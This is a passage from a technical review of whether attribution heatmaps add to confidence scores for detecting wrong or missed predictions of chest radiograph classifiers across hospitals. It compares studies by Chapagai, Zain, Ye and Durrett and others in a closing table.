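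The study's counts suggest that something similar happened with DenseNet. It flagged infiltration on 195 radiographs in Hanoi, but only 58 radiographs in the whole Hanoi set had it, so at least 70% of these flags were wrong. Their median enrichment was 1.33, the second lowest of any finding. Enlarged hearts had the highest median, 1.94. They were four times as common in Hanoi as at the NIH, and they made up 15% of DenseNet's flags in Hanoi, compared with 3% at the NIH. In Hanoi, a detector that rated flags with concentrated heatmaps as more reliable would largely have been rating flags for enlarged hearts above flags for infiltration.

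Results for single findings support this reading. Among cases where a finding had at least 20 right and 20 wrong flags at a site, enrichment beat chance in 3 of 20 for DenseNet and none of 23 for ViT. The margin beat chance in 14 of the DenseNet cases and 18 of the ViT cases.

Noisy labels may also contribute. The NIH labels come from software that reads radiology reports, whereas the Hanoi labels are the consensus of five radiologists. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), neither the NIH reports nor the labelling algorithms are public, so outsiders can't check the labels against the text. Some of the NIH "false positives" are probably real findings that the software missed.

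If such flags resemble other correct flags, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5. For example, suppose a score has a true AUROC of 0.70, but 20% of the flags counted as wrong are right. The measured AUROC is then $0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.66$. This noise could hide a weak positive relation at the NIH, but it couldn't create a negative one unless the mislabelled flags had more concentrated heatmaps than other correct flags.

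The datasets also differ in view position. All the Hanoi radiographs are postero-anterior (the X-rays pass from back to front), while 38% of the NIH test images are antero-posterior (front to back). *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* compares only postero-anterior images across four datasets because view position is a well-known source of differences between datasets. Chapagai and colleagues can't say how much each cause contributed.

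Refitting the detector with labels from the new hospital can correct the sign of enrichment's weight. In Hanoi, the refitted weight was +0.348, but the AUROC for DenseNet's flags rose by only 0.009 (confidence interval -0.008 to +0.024). Refitting didn't clearly improve the detection of wrong flags at any site for either network.

### Missed findings

Local labels did make enrichment useful for negative predictions, where an error is a missed finding. DenseNet's missed findings had more concentrated heatmaps than its correct negatives, so the AUROC of enrichment was below 0.5: 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Reversing the score would raise the Stanford AUROC to 0.700, about the same as the margin's 0.697. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which the network's evidence from the chest was strong but not quite enough to cross the threshold.

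The detector fitted at the NIH made almost no use of this pattern, and adding enrichment to it raised the AUROC for missed findings by at most 0.008. The gains were larger after refitting on local labels. Enrichment added 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for ViT at Stanford, and 0.024 for DenseNet in Hanoi, with all three confidence intervals excluding zero. These are the study's best results for attributions, but they come from an exploratory analysis that the researchers added later.

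The gains may arise because enrichment indicates which finding is in question, information the hospital already has. Based on the reported sensitivities, about 310 of DenseNet's 595 missed findings at Stanford were enlarged hearts or oedema, the two findings for which it lost the most sensitivity there. If the NIH threshold for enlarged hearts is too high for Stanford, a patient with an enlarged heart can score far below it and look like a confident negative. Heatmaps for enlarged hearts also tend to be concentrated, at least when the network flags the finding.

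A control in which the refitted detector receives the name of the finding instead of the enrichment could settle this. Chapagai and colleagues don't report one, but they conclude that a hospital should use its labelled cases to retune thresholds and confidence scores.

Their null result for flags applies only to enrichment, which reduces a whole heatmap to one number. They acknowledge that other summaries, such as the disagreement between attribution methods, might behave differently. Some findings were rare at the new hospitals, with only 16 collapsed lungs at Stanford. They didn't run a reader study, so the results don't show how radiologists would use heatmaps at a new hospital.

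### Other studies of chest radiographs

Enrichment can't detect a heatmap on the wrong part of the chest. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) checked location by comparing attributions with boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. The study computed 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three networks on VinDr-CXR images. The overlap was modest even for correct predictions. The best network scored only 0.153 for the share of its attribution inside the boxes.

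The attributions often highlighted a real abnormality when the network had named the wrong one. In these cases, the concentration of attribution on the abnormal region was 9.8% above a calculated chance level, a highly significant difference. A radiologist who checked the highlighted region would find something wrong with the patient, which could easily make the incorrect label more convincing.

Zain and colleagues also divide missed findings into attentive misses, where the attribution covers the abnormality, and blind misses, where it doesn't. For one of the networks, a transformer called Swin-B, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed enlarged heart. This fits the near misses that Chapagai and colleagues describe. But the division requires boxes drawn by radiologists, so it can't flag a missed finding on a new radiograph. The selection rule also excluded three important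 findings, including collapsed lungs.

Chapagai and colleagues discuss two further studies. Ademola and Bodhani (2026) combined the quality of an explanation with the model's confidence to decide when a model should defer to a person, with marginal gains within a single dataset. Mamun, Khansur and colleagues (2026) measured the share of attribution inside the lungs for whole groups of patients. This share stayed largely stable on data from elsewhere while calibration got worse, so a hospital that monitored only the heatmaps would have missed the decline in calibration.

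The reliability of confidence can also change between hospitals. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) moved networks from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, and measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. For a ResNet, the error fell from 0.080 to 0.022 for collapsed lungs but rose from 0.100 to 0.181 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). A detector that applies one rule to the probabilities of all findings will therefore rank some of them badly. Confidence is the best available baseline in these studies, but its AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69 for flags is closer to chance (0.5) than to perfect separation (1).

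In the same study, a DenseNet and a ResNet swapped ranks between the hospitals. The DenseNet's heatmaps for collapsed lungs were concentrated on the upper right lung, where medical procedures apparently tended to cause the condition at Stanford. The ResNet's heatmaps were more spread out, and the ResNet transferred better. The DenseNet had the neater heatmaps but had learned a local pattern. Knowing this helps in choosing between models, but it doesn't identify the patients either network misclassified.

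### A changed population and a wrong prediction

Attributions are better at revealing that a group of patients has changed. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, DenseNet's heatmaps were significantly less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and for four of ten in Hanoi. For enlarged hearts at Stanford, the median enrichment fell from 1.94 to 1.71. The pooled medians differed by only about 0.01 because the mix of findings had also changed. ViT's pooled enrichment instead rose by 0.20 at Stanford.

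Averaging over many flags makes small differences detectable. Suppose enrichment is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 at each of two hospitals, and averages 1.6 at the first and 1.5 at the second. With 1,000 flags from each, the difference in averages is more than seven times its standard error, so a monitor would certainly detect it. But a single flag from the first hospital would have higher enrichment than a single flag from the second only about 59% of the time. Even knowing which hospital a flag came from wouldn't reveal whether it was correct, because the heatmaps of right and wrong predictions may shift together.

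A shift in the heatmaps doesn't show whether the model is less accurate overall, either. DenseNet's heatmaps became less concentrated for some findings at both new sites. Its average classification AUROC over the shared findings fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, perhaps because the labels there are cleaner.

*Explanation Shift* uses an artificial example to show that monitoring SHAP values can detect a change in the data that monitoring each feature separately misses. Two features each follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and a model learns to predict their product. The features are uncorrelated in the old data and have a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. With 50,000 samples from each dataset, tests on the separate features found no significant change (p = 0.33 and p = 0.60), but tests on the SHAP values gave p-values below $10^{-147}$.

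If the correct output is still the product, the model should be about as accurate as before, so this very large statistical signal may not correspond to any extra errors. The change would probably have shown up in the model's outputs too, because the average product rises from 0 to 0.2.

Local accuracy means that two inputs with different outputs must differ in at least one SHAP value, so any change in the predictions also appears in the SHAP values. But such a change doesn't have to involve errors. *Explanation Shift* cites theorems showing that a model's degradation cannot be predicted from unlabelled data alone, and it claims only to give engineers hints about what has changed.

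### Comparing the positive and negative results

The table covers the main automatic detectors. "Labelled errors" means that the method learned from examples that somebody had marked as wrong predictions.

| Study | Data | Attribution summary | Labelled errors | Confidence baseline | New site | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text messages | Divergence of SHAP topic shares from a typical profile | No, but labels identify correct predictions | Yes | No, other half of the same data | Better than confidence in 2 of 12 comparisons |
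| Arslan and colleagues | Nine tables, mostly from banking | All SHAP values | Yes | No, only the first classifier alone | No | Median F1 gain of 0.34 points on positive predictions |
| Ye and Durrett | Questions and sentence pairs | Sums over kinds of words | Yes, 500 labelled answers per dataset | Yes, plus a second model without attributions | New datasets, usually with local labels | 0.6 to 1.6 points beyond the second model on realistic questions |
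| Floreale and colleagues | Insulator photographs | Distance of the heatmap from typical ones | Yes | No | No | Accuracy up 8 points after people check 15% of images |
| Dong and colleagues | Photographs of metal parts | Overlap between two heatmaps | No | One threshold only | No | 10 of 19 missed defects caught, with 64 false alarms |
| Wu and colleagues | Digits and traffic signs | Number of pixels that guarantee the prediction | No | Yes | No | Competitive with confidence |
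| Chapagai and colleagues | Chest radiographs | Share of attribution in the chest, adjusted for area | Yes, to set the weights | Yes | Yes, two | No gain above 0.011 before local refitting |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from missing baselines. In the insulator study, for example, confidence alone might have achieved much of the large improvement. Zhang and colleagues did run a proper baseline. They concede that X-MAP doesn't always beat confidence numerically, and emphasise that its explanations are readable.

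The change of site explains why enrichment did harm in Hanoi, but not why it failed to help elsewhere. Even at the NIH, where the detector learned its weights, the gain was only 0.002 for DenseNet and smaller still for ViT. Confidence also had room for improvement. The margin's AUROCs on the radiographs were between 0.61 and 0.69, far below the 0.86 to 0.98 that confidence alone reached on text messages.

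A more important difference may be how much of the attribution each method uses. Floreale and colleagues trained a network on whole heatmaps to detect unusual ones. Chapagai and colleagues chose a single measure in advance, the share of attribution inside the chest, and a learned detector might find patterns in their heatmaps that this measure misses. But a learned detector can also pick up more patterns that are accidents of one dataset, and these may not hold at another hospital.

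How much attributions help also depends on the kind of error. They helped Ye and Durrett most on SQuAD-Adv, where the errors all had the same cause. False positives on radiographs have many causes, including scars, overlapping tissue and faulty labels, and the heatmaps for most of them highlight areas inside the chest.

Ye and Durrett's study is the strongest evidence that attributions add to confidence, but its results are closer to those on radiographs than they first appear. The gains on realistic questions were small and depended on labelled answers from the new dataset. Without those answers, the calibrators didn't reliably beat confidence.

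None of the studies trained a detector on whole attributions at one site and then compared it with the classifier's confidence at another. The insulator team could do this with photographs from another power grid.
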